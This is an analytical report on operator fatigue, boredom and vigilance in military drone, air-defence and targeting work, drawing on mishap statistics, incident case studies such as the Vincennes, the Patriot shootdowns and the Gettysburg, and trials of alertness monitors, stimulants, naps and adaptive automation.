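The US military classifies the human causes of accidents with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. Investigators look for failures at four levels and give each failure a code. The levels are what the crew did, the conditions that made a mistake more likely, supervision, and the wider organisation. If a pilot overlooks a falling oil-pressure reading at the end of a night shift, an investigator might record a breakdown in visual scan as the act, fatigue as a precondition and the pace of operations as an organisational cause.

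Taranto compared the original investigators' codes with those of a specialist in aerospace medicine and an aerospace physiologist, and found moderate to good agreement. Trained people therefore interpret an accident in fairly similar ways, but they could still agree on the wrong cause. If the investigator never asked how the crew had slept, for example, later readers cannot tell from the report whether fatigue contributed.

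The codes are also too coarse to test most theories of attention. Not paying attention, distraction, fixation and complacency have separate codes, but a single code covers both having too much to do and having too little, so an analyst cannot use it to tell an overwhelmed crew from an idle one. *Fatigue-Related Aviation Mishaps* (Gaines, Morris and Gunzelmann, 2020) lists the 34 codes that investigators assigned most often in fatigue-related mishaps, excluding those for fatigue itself, and none of them is for boredom.

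### Fatigue in Air Force records

Gaines and colleagues examined 19,920 US Air Force aviation mishaps from 2003 to 2018. They counted a mishap as fatigue-related if the investigator had assigned a code for fatigue or mental exhaustion, or had marked fatigue as a possible factor. The 773 mishaps that qualified were 3.9 percent of the total, but they accounted for $2.1 billion of the $11.7 billion total cost and for 32 deaths, none of which involved a drone.

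Fatigue appeared in 13.9 percent of mishaps with remotely piloted aircraft, compared with 3 to 6 percent for most other types. The comparison changes when it is limited to mishaps of similar severity. The table uses counts from the study. Mishaps are classed by the cost of the damage and the harm to people, and Class A is the most severe.

| Fatigue-related mishaps | Remotely piloted aircraft | All other aircraft |
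|---|---|---|
| Class A | 59 of 182 (32%) | 75 of 377 (20%) |
| Less severe | 28 of 446 (6%) | 611 of 18,915 (3%) |
| All | 87 of 628 (14%) | 686 of 19,292 (4%) |

Fatigue appears almost four times as often in drone mishaps as in mishaps involving other aircraft, but only 1.6 times as often within Class A and about twice as often in less severe mishaps. The overall gap is larger because 29 percent of drone mishaps were in Class A, compared with 2 percent for other aircraft, and investigators are more likely to find fatigue after an expensive crash. The Air Force requires them to look into human factors only after the two most severe classes of mishap. The remaining difference still suggests that fatigue is a bigger problem for drone crews, which is consistent with the surveys.

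Half of all fatigue-related mishaps happened between one and seven in the morning, when only 9 percent of all mishaps took place. People are sleepier then, but investigators may also assume that a mishap at four in the morning involved fatigue and that one at noon did not. There is some support for this in the least severe class, where 67 percent of fatigue-related mishaps fell within those six hours, compared with only 23 percent in Class A, where investigators have to consider human factors whatever the time. Minor accidents during ground work account for much of this pattern, so it may have little relevance to people at a control station.

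In the fatigue-related drone mishaps, investigators also cited inadequate written procedures in 40 percent of cases, unsuitable equipment in 33 percent and faulty instruments or warnings in 28 percent. For other aircraft, the highest corresponding figures were 18, 6 and 3 percent. A clear warning might have prevented some of these drone accidents even though the pilot was tired, and rest alone might not have. The records cannot show whether better warnings or more rest would have prevented more accidents.

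### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and weapons control, correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military code, and the captain took it for an Iranian fighter. He had only a few minutes to decide while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

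Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that the system had worked as designed. He concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the readings to fit that expectation. Easterbrook's theory that stress narrows attention may explain why they overlooked evidence that the aircraft was civilian, but it is a weaker explanation for why they reported a descent when the screen showed a climb.

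Another possible explanation is the display, which gave altitude as a number and did not show directly whether an aircraft was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. The military code may have come from a different aircraft on the ground at the airport. Critics have also blamed the captain for pursuing the gunboats, which left him little time to consider the airliner. The case is good evidence that a crew under attack can misread accurate information, but it does not show how crews perform on long, quiet watches.

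### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The operators had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the computer, but they accepted its classification, partly because of poor training, according to Coco. Early in April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

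The British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, the battery was operating without a link to the wider air-defence network, and the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. More attentive operators would still have had only a minute to work out that the computer was wrong, and they would have lacked the most obvious way to check.

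In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also blamed poor identification and a lack of shared information. It added that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriots defended. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, false alarms would have been as common as real missiles. Operators trained to trust the software were badly prepared for those odds.

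John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for the US Army, studied the crews afterwards. A general had asked him about their lack of vigilance and uncritical trust in automation. Hawley thought both were predictable results of how the Army had designed and staffed the system. The Army had automated the work without deciding what the operators should still do, and its routine drills did not teach them when the computer was likely to be wrong. If he was right, telling operators to pay more attention would have achieved little.

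Hawley's account is the strongest link between a shootdown and the problems of a monitoring job, since a Patriot crew may wait for days and then have a minute to decide. But it is an expert's interpretation, and nobody measured how alert the operators were before either shootdown. The crew that shot down the Tornado did respond to the track on their screen. They seem to have trusted the computer too much, which an alert crew can also do.

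Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that management by consent, in which a person must approve an action before the system takes it, provides a natural fail-safe. Under management by exception, the harm depends partly on how long a person takes to notice and correct a failure. A weapon with no supervision might keep firing at the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew's approval did not save the aircraft, because the operators based it on the computer's mistake. Scharre may still be right that human approval limits how many times a mistake is repeated.

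### The Uruzgan airstrike, 2010

On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada spent more than three hours following three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. The crew suspected that the people in the vehicles were fighters planning to attack American special forces in the area. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, which were carrying civilians. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages counted 23.

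The Predator's video was not clear enough to identify the passengers. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported seeing children, but the Predator crew doubted this and played it down to the commander on the ground. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's inquiry, blamed the crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting. He also faulted command posts for failing to analyse the information and pass it on.

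Air Force officials later told The New York Times that the crew had suffered from information overload, because it had to watch the video while keeping up with dozens of text and radio exchanges. This workload could well have made it easier to lose track of a report about children. But overload alone should have made the crew miss signs of weapons as well as signs of civilians, and its errors were mostly in one direction. It readily accepted evidence that the passengers were fighters and questioned evidence that they were not. In signal detection theory, this pattern looks more like a low cutoff for identifying an enemy than a failure to notice the evidence.

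Unlike the operators in the Patriot case, the Predator crew had hours to reconsider. The extra time may have made matters worse, because each ambiguous movement seemed to confirm what the crew already believed. No software had proposed the target, so Uruzgan is evidence about how people interpret drone video when they expect to see an enemy, but not about how they would treat a machine's recommendation.

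### Target approvals in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military was using software called Lavender to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His account relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. Sources said the main check was whether the target was a man, even though the military knew the software was wrong in about one case in ten.

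The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to independently examine whether each target met the requirements of international law and its own rules.

If the officer's account is accurate, such short reviews were probably due less to fatigue than to the organisation's decision about how much checking to require. Ninety approvals at 20 seconds each take only half an hour, so even a reviewer with a long list had time to look more closely. But even a fully alert reviewer may have had no instruction to examine the evidence. Abraham's sources described pressure to produce more targets and said that the military had approved general use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample by hand.

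Later reporting has revealed more about the rules for strikes than about how reviewers checked targets. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that the Israeli military had loosened its rules at the start of the war, allowing mid-ranking officers to order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. Looser rules could lead to more wrongful deaths even if every reviewer checked carefully. No public inquiry appears to have released records of how long reviewers spent on each target or which evidence they opened. Without such records, nobody outside the military can tell whether 20-second reviews were typical.

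### USS Gettysburg, 2024

At about two in the morning on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s as they returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the fleet. The two people in that jet ejected and survived. The missile aimed at the second jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

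The Gettysburg's systems gave its crew poor information about nearby aircraft. Friendly aircraft normally identify themselves by sharing their positions over a data link called Link 16 and by answering electronic queries from an identification system. Both systems had been failing for weeks. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the data link went down for about three hours that evening, and the ship labelled the two returning jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

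The Washington Times (2025) reports that while the jets were returning, a new shift took over in the ship's combat information center, where the crew tracks aircraft and controls the weapons. The new operators did not know about the fault in the identification system, and people on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators cited distractions among those on watch and the false belief that both systems were working.

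The ship fired its two missiles about a minute apart. Someone called out on the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might be firing on its own side, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

The Navy's investigators held the ship's captain chiefly responsible, concluding that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They also found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.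 Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* takes these phrases to refer to the people on watch, who are supposed to challenge assumptions when information conflicts.

The evidence on fatigue is thin. According to the Brazilian news site Ubirata Online, the investigators noted that crew fatigue may have played a role. The Navy's summary does not mention fatigue, and the Navy removed much of the Gettysburg report before publishing it. A crew fighting at two in the morning could plausibly have lost sleep. Declining attention over a long watch is a less likely explanation, at least for the operators who had just come on shift.

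The change of shift may have done more harm than a long watch would have, because operators who had been at their consoles all evening might have remembered that the identification system was unreliable. Shorter watches would mean more handovers, and so more chances to forget to pass on a known fault. Having each new shift read and acknowledge a written list of faulty equipment would reduce the risk without making anyone work longer.

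Software faults and lack of practice are also strong explanations. Navy officers told TWZ that the identification problem affected many ships, and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. The night was also busy. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an account in which the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air.

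The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong in light of all the information available to him. They had months to gather that information, but he had only minutes to find the relevant parts, and the people and systems he relied on were giving him a false picture. Still, others in the room could have questioned the label on the track, so the Navy had some reason to blame the crew as well as the equipment.

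### Boredom and hindsight

Investigators can find exhaustion when they look for it, because duty rosters and interviews can show how long people worked and slept. After two American destroyers collided with other vessels in 2017, killing 17 sailors, inquiries found that the crews were badly trained, severely overworked and regularly short of sleep. In February 2025 the aircraft carrier Truman collided with a merchant ship near Egypt, and Breaking Defense reports that investigators compared that accident directly with the two in 2017.

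Accident and combat investigations rarely measure boredom, which is hard to assess after the event. An emergency can change how people remember the quiet hours before it, and someone facing punishment has good reason not to admit to daydreaming. System logs record when an operator used the controls, but not whether the operator was watching the screen in between. An accident report that doesn't mention boredom is therefore weak evidence that the crew was not bored.

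Armed forces also tend to investigate errors that leave evidence, so combat inquiries probably overrepresent busy crews that acted wrongly, compared with crews that had little to do and missed something. Shooting down a friendly aircraft leaves wreckage and witnesses, but a bored sensor operator who fails to notice a man planting a bomb may never learn that there was anything to see.

Knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge a crew fairly. Coco recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer's warning of an American missile attack. People admire his caution because no missiles were coming. If a Patriot crew had shown the same caution towards a real missile, an inquiry might well have accused the crew of inattention.

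To find out whether fatigue or boredom causes accidents, researchers would need to compare shifts that had accidents with similar shifts that did not. Bad sleep before 40 percent of accidents would mean little if crews had also slept badly before 40 percent of ordinary shifts. Air Force mishap records contain only the accidents. Gaines and colleagues could not say how much riskier night work was because they had no readily available figures for the number of operations at each hour.

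## Trials of alertness monitoring and countermeasures

Accident investigators usually have to guess how alert an operator was. A sensor that tracked alertness during the watch could give them a record and perhaps warn the crew in time. Reaction-time tests, eye trackers and sleep records can identify very sleepy people fairly well, but there is little evidence that any device can identify an operator who is rested but bored on a real shift. Caffeine and naps help people who have lost sleep, but most remedies for monotony have been tested only in small trials, some of which found no benefit.

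### Reaction-time tests

The standard test of sleepiness is the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person presses a button whenever a number appears. The Predator crews at Nellis reacted about a tenth more slowly on it by the end of a shift.

Mathias Basner and Joshua Rubinstein tried a three-minute version of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test in 2011. They kept 36 volunteers awake for 34 hours and, every two hours, gave them the test and a simulated search of luggage for threats. From the number of lapses, or very slow responses, the researchers could tell whether volunteers were searching well, moderately well or poorly. But they chose the cutoffs that best fitted these volunteers, none of whom was a professional luggage screener, so the cutoffs could work less well for other people or on real shifts.

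The three-minute test suits the start of a shift better than the middle. A drone pilot who took it every hour would stop watching the aircraft for three minutes each time, and the interruption might itself wake the pilot up. In Reichenbach's experiment, a night without sleep added only 16 milliseconds to the average reaction time. Because reaction times also differ between people, a unit would need to compare each person with their own rested score. Someone who is bored but not tired will probably pass, because the test is a change from the task that bored them.

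### Predicting fatigue from sleep

Software can estimate fatigue before a shift starts. Most models assume that pressure to sleep builds while a person is awake and drains away during sleep, and that the body clock adds a daily rhythm. In a well-known version from the 1980s, sleep pressure runs from 0 to 1 and follows two curves:

while awake: pressure = 1 − (1 − pressure on waking) × e^(−hours awake / 18.2)

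while asleep: pressure = pressure at bedtime × e^(−hours asleep / 4.2)

Someone who wakes with a sleep pressure of 0.10 reaches 0.63 after 16 hours awake. Eight hours of sleep lower it to 0.09, but four hours lower it only to 0.24. If the same person sleeps four hours every night, sleep pressure at bedtime reaches 0.70 on the first day and 0.76 on the second, then stops rising.

In an experiment published in 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited healthy adults to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. The participants' lapses of attention kept increasing throughout, although they felt only slightly sleepier after the first few days. A simple model that misses this continuing decline could underestimate the fatigue of a crew that has slept badly for months, and the crew could underestimate it too. Later models add a slower process to account for the decline.

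The best test on real shifts comes from railways. For the US Federal Railroad Administration, Steven Hursh and colleagues used the model to rate train crews from their work histories over the 30 days before 400 accidents with human causes and 1,000 with other causes. Accidents with human causes became more likely as the crew's rating got worse, but accidents with other causes did not. Air Force mishap records lack such a comparison. The railway result concerns average risk across many crews and does not show that the model can predict which pilot will miss something on a given night.

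Forecasts tailored to the individual may help. *Efficacy of Fatigue Countermeasures on Cognitive Performance and Operational Safety* (Alzahrani, Alessa and colleagues, 2025) points to 2B-Alert Web, a tool that predicts performance from a person's sleep and caffeine intake. None of these models accounts for monotony, so a rested pilot in the sixth hour of an uneventful orbit would get a good score.

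### Eye tracking

An eye tracker can record where people look, how long their gaze rests there, how it jumps from place to place, how wide their pupils are and how often they blink. These signals are easy to collect but hard to interpret. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* (Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues, 2021), a review of 80 studies, reports that people's eyes make fewer jumps both when they are tired and when the task is difficult. People blink more both when they are tired and when they have little to do. A commander relying on an alarm based on eye jumps alone would not know whether to give the operator more work or less.

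Sleepiness is easier to detect than daydreaming because the eyelids droop. In 1998 David Dinges and colleagues kept 14 volunteers awake for 42 hours and found that the share of time their eyes were nearly closed tracked lapses on a reaction-time test more closely than brain waves, blinks or head movements did. Alzahrani and colleagues cite a later study in which automated eye measures predicted drowsiness in drivers. A bored operator daydreaming with open eyes would not trigger an alarm based on eye closure.

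A measure that works in the simulator can also fail in the aircraft. Alzahrani and colleagues describe a test of eye-tracking glasses on 14 Indian Air Force pilots. The pilots' eyes settled on new points more often during take-off, landing and manoeuvres. Pupil size distinguished different flying conditions in the simulator but not in the air, where the light kept changing. Lighting in a drone control station is steadier, though a bright image on the screen also narrows the pupil.

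Eye tracking can be used more simply, without guessing the operator's state of mind. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) used software that highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles without the air traffic controller looking at it. At 240 knots, that takes about 22 seconds. An air-defence display could highlight tracks the operator hasn't looked at in the same way, but it wouldn't detect when an operator had looked at a track without taking anything in.

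### Pupils, heartbeats and brain signals

Wide pupils can accompany either good or poor performance. In experiments on mental fatigue, people's pupils shrink and their performance drops as they stop trying. In experiments on workload, pupils widen and performance drops because the task has become too hard. Pütz, Mertens and colleagues (2024) argue in *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance* that pupil size mainly reflects how much mental effort a person is making. To predict performance, a designer also needs to know how much effort the task requires.

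In one experiment, 50 people watched 15 gauges for ten blocks of nine minutes. Three times a minute, a gauge reached the end of its scale and the person had to click a button. The blocks alternated between easier and harder versions, and in the last two, people could earn a bonus for responding quickly. Once the researchers allowed for difficulty, people responded faster when their pupils were wider and when the intervals between their heartbeats varied more. The heartbeat result is odd, because mental effort normally makes the heartbeat more regular. Pupil size looks like the better guide, at least under constant light, because it agreed with people's own ratings of their state, unlike heartbeat.

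Differences between people are usually much larger than the changes a detector must find. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, had 40 people do several simulated flying tasks at once. The average interval between heartbeats was 845 milliseconds when the computer handled one task and 833 when they did it by hand. The standard deviation was about 121 milliseconds, ten times that difference. A heart monitor would need a baseline for each operator before its readings meant much. Wojciechowski, Wojtowicz and Błaszczyk (2025), in *Effect of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mission Difficulty Level*, measured the heartbeat and breathing of 14 drone pilots in simulated missions of varying difficulty. Such studies can show how the body responds to a harder mission, but that does not establish whether a pilot is about to miss something.

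Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Slow waves, called theta and alpha, tend to strengthen as people become drowsy, and faster beta waves strengthen when they are alert. In 1995 Alan Pope and colleagues combined them into an engagement index:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

The index can change too quickly to be useful on its own. *Toward a Hybrid Passive BCI for the Modulation of Sustained Attention (2019)* describes a video game that used it to set the difficulty, which shifted so fast that players were sometimes overloaded.

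Newer systems use an algorithm trained on each person. Di Flumeri's team trained theirs on a 15-minute quiet watch just before the experiment. The first five minutes, when the air traffic controllers answered two questions about the traffic, were labelled as high vigilance, and the last five as low vigilance. The algorithm may have learned to recognise drowsiness, or just the difference between answering questions and sitting still. There was no independent record of lapses to check it against. Because this kind of system is retrained for each person, it has not been shown to work on people it was not trained on.

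Monitoring brain blood flow is even less ready for use. *Toward a Hybrid Passive BCI for the Modulation of Sustained Attention* notes that Boyer's near-infrared sensors, which showed a weaker response in the middle of a long watch, did not detect changes in workload. The sensors' light sources can also add noise to an EEG recording. The sensors are uncomfortable enough that, although the task lasted only 90 minutes, the researchers told participants they could leave if the discomfort became unbearable.

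### Two false alarms for every true one

An attention-lapse detector that is right 90 percent of the time can still give mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks an operator once a minute during an eight-hour shift, and the operator's attention has lapsed in 24 of the 480 minutes. If it detects 90 percent of the lapses (its sensitivity), it gives about 22 true alarms. If it gives no alarm in 90 percent of the other 456 minutes (its specificity), it gives about 46 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms are correct.

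| Sensitivity and specificity | Minutes with lapses | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 24 | 22 | 46 | 32% |
| 90% and 90% | 10 | 9 | 47 | 16% |
| 90% and 99% | 24 | 22 | 5 | 83% |

The share of alarms that are false rises as operators become more attentive. For a detector to be useful, specificity therefore matters more than catching every lapse. In the first row, an alarm sounds about every seven minutes, and many operators would learn to ignore it.

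Waiting for two alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about five a shift if errors were random, but in practice errors often persist, for instance when an operator's glasses confuse the camera for an hour. Waiting a second minute would also be too slow for an air-defence crew.

How much errors matter depends on how a unit responds to an alarm. An unnecessary brief vibration of the seat does little harm. Relieving the operator requires a handover, and with the detector in the first row, two out of three handovers would be unnecessary.

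### Reluctance to be monitored

Operators have reason to distrust alertness monitors. Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, acknowledge that workers may fear constant monitoring will be used to judge and remove them. Military pilots can lose their flying status on medical grounds, so a record of drowsiness could end a pilot's career. Crews who expect this may cover the camera or learn to hold their eyes wide open in front of it.

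People asked to report how they feel may not do so regularly. Grzeszczuk and colleagues mention a two-week experiment in a simulated lunar base in which even the researchers taking part failed to complete short reports regularly. For that reason they favour automatic sensors, which they propose to test first on volunteers playing simple games, then in more realistic simulators and finally at work. They wrote that projects to monitor air traffic controllers were still in testing as of 2025. A military unit could gain some trust by showing warnings only to the operator, but it would then have no record to use in planning shifts.

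### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth found that a half-hour break completely restored performance that had declined during a watch. A later experiment by Helton and Russell compared rest with other interruptions and found that people recovered best when they did nothing. A pilot who spends a break answering email may therefore recover less than one who sits outside.

These experiments used simple displays and do not show how long a drone crew's breaks should be. Staffing also limits break length. One spare operator could in principle give six others a ten-minute break every hour. With a two-minute handover before and after each break, the same operator could cover only four, and would get no break of their own.

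Rotating people between jobs would require fewer staff. An air-defence crew could swap the person watching for new tracks with the one handling communications. Drone crews can swap less easily because the pilot and sensor operator have different qualifications. Swaps also create a risk that operators will take over without knowing that a system has failed, which contributed to the Gettysburg shootdown. No trial in serving drone or missile crews has established whether the gain in alertness outweighs the loss of continuity.

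### Naps and sleep

The evidence from real work is better for naps. In a NASA study published in 1994, Mark Rosekind and colleagues followed airline pilots on long flights across the Pacific. Twelve had a planned 40-minute rest in their seats during the quiet middle of each flight, and nine had none. The pilots who could rest usually slept, for an average of 26 minutes. Later in the flight they reacted faster than the others and showed fewer signs of brief, involuntary sleep.

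Airline pilots in mid-ocean have a job similar to that of a drone pilot on a long transit, and other crew members kept flying the aircraft while one slept. But the groups studied were small, and the pilots' schedules had left them short of sleep. A nap would do much less for a rested operator who is bored. People can also be groggy for several minutes after a nap, so an operator who sleeps beside an armed console should not be the one who has to answer the first alarm.

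Better sleep at home would reduce the need for naps. Alzahrani and colleagues report that a talking therapy for insomnia has improved sleep and reduced fatigue in military personnel and shift workers. At Nellis, fatigue did not fall after the squadron revised its shift schedule. More than half the participants there met the criteria for shift-work sleep disorder, so the therapy might have helped them more than another change of shifts.

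### Caffeine and other stimulants

Stimulants have the best trial evidence of any remedy. Alzahrani and colleagues searched for research since 2014 on keeping military pilots and aircrew alert and found only seven studies, five of which tested drugs. None tested naps, breaks or work schedules, and none specifically recruited drone crews.

In a trial published in 2023, Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues gave 30 people in military aviation 300 milligrams of caffeine, about as much as in three cups of coffee, during one night awake and a placebo during another. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which one was given on which night. Performance declined less with caffeine, and regular coffee drinkers benefited as much as others.

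A related trial compared caffeine with modafinil, a prescription drug that promotes wakefulness, in 32 employees of the Dutch air force. Both drugs shortened reaction times and reduced sleepiness, and people who coped worst with lost sleep benefited most. Only modafinil clearly reduced lapses. Neither drug made people more accurate at keeping a marker on a moving target.

Reports from operations are more favorable than the trial results. Dutch fighter pilots took modafinil on 192 flights and reported a benefit on 95 percent. But nobody took a placebo, and in two-thirds of cases the pilots took the drug as a precaution, so many of those flights might have gone as well without it. In a placebo-controlled trial of 12 military pilots who stayed awake for 27 hours, modafinil did not significantly improve simulated flying. Galantamine, also tested, helped the pilots hold altitude but made them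 fly more slowly. Neither drug brought flight accuracy back to normal.

Side effects matter more for crews who must do the same shift the next night. Only one of the 75 Dutch pilots reported a side effect that affected duty, and the pilots reported no harm to their sleep. Caffeine may be more of a problem because the body takes about five hours to clear half a dose. A night-shift worker who takes 300 milligrams at four in the morning still has about 150 in the body when trying to sleep at nine.

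Caffeine might also help a rested person on a dull watch. In a study of 29 Thai trainee pilots, a low dose improved vigilance in both good and poor sleepers, but only the good sleepers also reacted faster. The study had no placebo group, so practice or expectation could explain part of the gain. Alzahrani and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which a weak electric current through the scalp sustained vigilance for longer than caffeine did, but the technique remains unexplored in cockpits.

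### The MIT alert study

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested a very simple remedy for boredom, a chime reminding operators to look at the screen, on the nine MIT students who each supervised simulated vehicles for two four-hour sessions. They got the idea from the runner-up in Hart's experiment, who had done well by repeatedly checking his vehicles during a long argument. They thought other people might do as well if software prompted them to switch their attention in the same way.

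The alert was four short chimes like a doorbell, which the students heard through wireless headphones even if they walked around the room. The number of alerts rose and fell in cycles over the four hours. Each student had one session with alerts and one without, in random order. The researchers scored performance much as Hart had.

The alerts brought no significant benefit, and average scores were slightly lower with them. The students were already paying attention most of the time, and some said the chimes confused them because these reminders to pay attention came while they were already using the simulation. The alerts followed a fixed schedule, regardless of what the students were doing. Silencing them for a few minutes after each mouse click would have avoided some of this confusion.

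The most distracted student may have benefited from the alerts. He ignored the screen for 31 percent of the session with alerts, and he was the only one whose attention rose and fell with the number of chimes. He scored above the group's average with alerts and below it without them. Mkrtchyan and colleagues took this as a sign that alerts could help easily distracted people.

However, the student's own score was lower with alerts than without. He had the alerts in his first session, so inexperience might have hidden a benefit. But he beat the average in that session partly because the average was lower. The correlation with the chimes is also weak evidence, because nine separate tests at the usual threshold have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

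An experiment on nine people could reliably detect only a very large benefit, of about one standard deviation, so its result is a poor reason to reject alerts altogether. The researchers wanted to repeat it with people who have trouble sustaining attention, which would be a much fairer test.

### Feedback, extra tasks and planted targets

A display can show operators how attentive they seem to be, instead of sounding an alert. *Toward a Hybrid Passive BCI for the Modulation of Sustained Attention* reports an experiment in which 30 people managed stock for a simulated business for 90 minutes. Short periods of decision-making alternated with longer periods of watching sales. For one group, the screen's background changed colour continuously with the EEG engagement index, turning amber and then red as attention fell. Another group got feedback tied to events in the task, and a third got none.

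People with continuous feedback missed an estimated 7.5 percent of possible sales, compared with 9.8 percent for those without feedback. Event-based feedback hardly helped, with 9.6 percent of sales missed. Both feedback groups also used the controls more, about 3.4 times a minute instead of 2.7. The extra use may be harmless in a stock-control task, but Hart's volunteers made target tracking worse when they intervened more. The trial had only about ten people in each group, and only one version of the feedback worked, so a larger trial should check the result.

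There is even less evidence that extra tasks help. Kelley's test of a camera task and bright light was too small to show whether either helped. The 1993 experiment on complacency showed that other work can also draw operators' attention away from the automation they are supposed to check.

Planted targets address people's tendency to stop reporting things they rarely see. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the high miss rate in their simulated baggage searches. Short bursts of searches with many targets, followed by immediate feedback, made people more willing to report the rare targets that came afterwards, but also increased false alarms.

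Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, and a military unit could similarly insert bad proposals into a target reviewer's queue. If one real proposal in 100 is wrong, adding four planted errors for every 100 real proposals raises the share of wrong proposals to about 5 percent and adds 4 percent to the reviewer's work. The system would have to block every planted proposal before it could lead to a strike. It would be reckless to plant a false track in a live missile battery that fires unless someone stops it, so the battery's crew would need to practise in a simulator.

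### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation adjusts the computer's share of the work to the operator's state. It can take work away from an overloaded operator or hand work back to one who is losing alertness.

The best evidence concerns overload. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell (2007) had people supervise simulated drones while an algorithm estimated their workload from brain, heart and eye signals. When the estimate was high, the system made the task easier by slowing the vehicles. People performed better with this help than with none, and better than when the help came at random, which shows that its timing mattered. The help improved performance more when the researchers set the threshold for each person separately. A crew facing an incoming missile could not use this method, because they can't slow the missile down.

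A system can also use a person's performance as the trigger instead of sensor readings. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, studied people supervising several air and ground vehicles under high load. Automatic target recognition switched on only when a person began to miss changes on a map. People noticed more changes and had a lower workload than when it was on all the time. This method needs a steady stream of small changes to measure performance, which a quiet watch may not provide.

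Di Flumeri and colleagues tested a system that gave work back to air traffic controllers when their vigilance was low. Fourteen professional controllers in Italy each completed two 45-minute simulations in which automation handled about 100 aircraft and they mostly watched. In one simulation, the system checked their EEG vigilance scores every five minutes. If the scores were mainly low, it handed back tasks such as giving aircraft speed and altitude instructions, and it also highlighted possible conflicts and prompted them with questions about the traffic.

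When the system could hand work back to them, the controllers spent 39 percent of the time in a state it classed as low vigilance, compared with 60 percent when automation stayed high. They also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner. But the researchers used the same EEG score to decide when to hand work back and to measure whether doing so had helped. Someone who starts clicking and answering questions will probably produce different brain signals even if they are no better at spotting a conflict. The researchers had no measure of performance, because under full automation the controllers had nothing to do that could be scored.

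The eye-tracking results can also be interpreted in more than one way. The researchers had planned to treat more frequent fixations as a sign of vigilance, but when the controllers made fewer fixations with adaptive automation, the researchers suggested that the controllers were looking at each aircraft more carefully. Ratings of workload and mind-wandering did not differ significantly. Four of the ten researchers worked for the company BrainSigns, and the scoring algorithm was patented.

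Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had no condition that handed tasks back at random. If random handbacks worked equally well, a timer could replace the EEG cap. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* reports that air traffic controllers performed better when this kind of system was switched on. Di Flumeri's experiment can't support that claim because it didn't measure performance.

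Handing work back to operators may help them keep their skills, a benefit that EEG scores would not measure. *I think, therefore I hit* points out that cognitive skills fade much faster than motor skills and need regular practice. An operator who occasionally plans a route or classifies a track by hand is better prepared to take over in an emergency.

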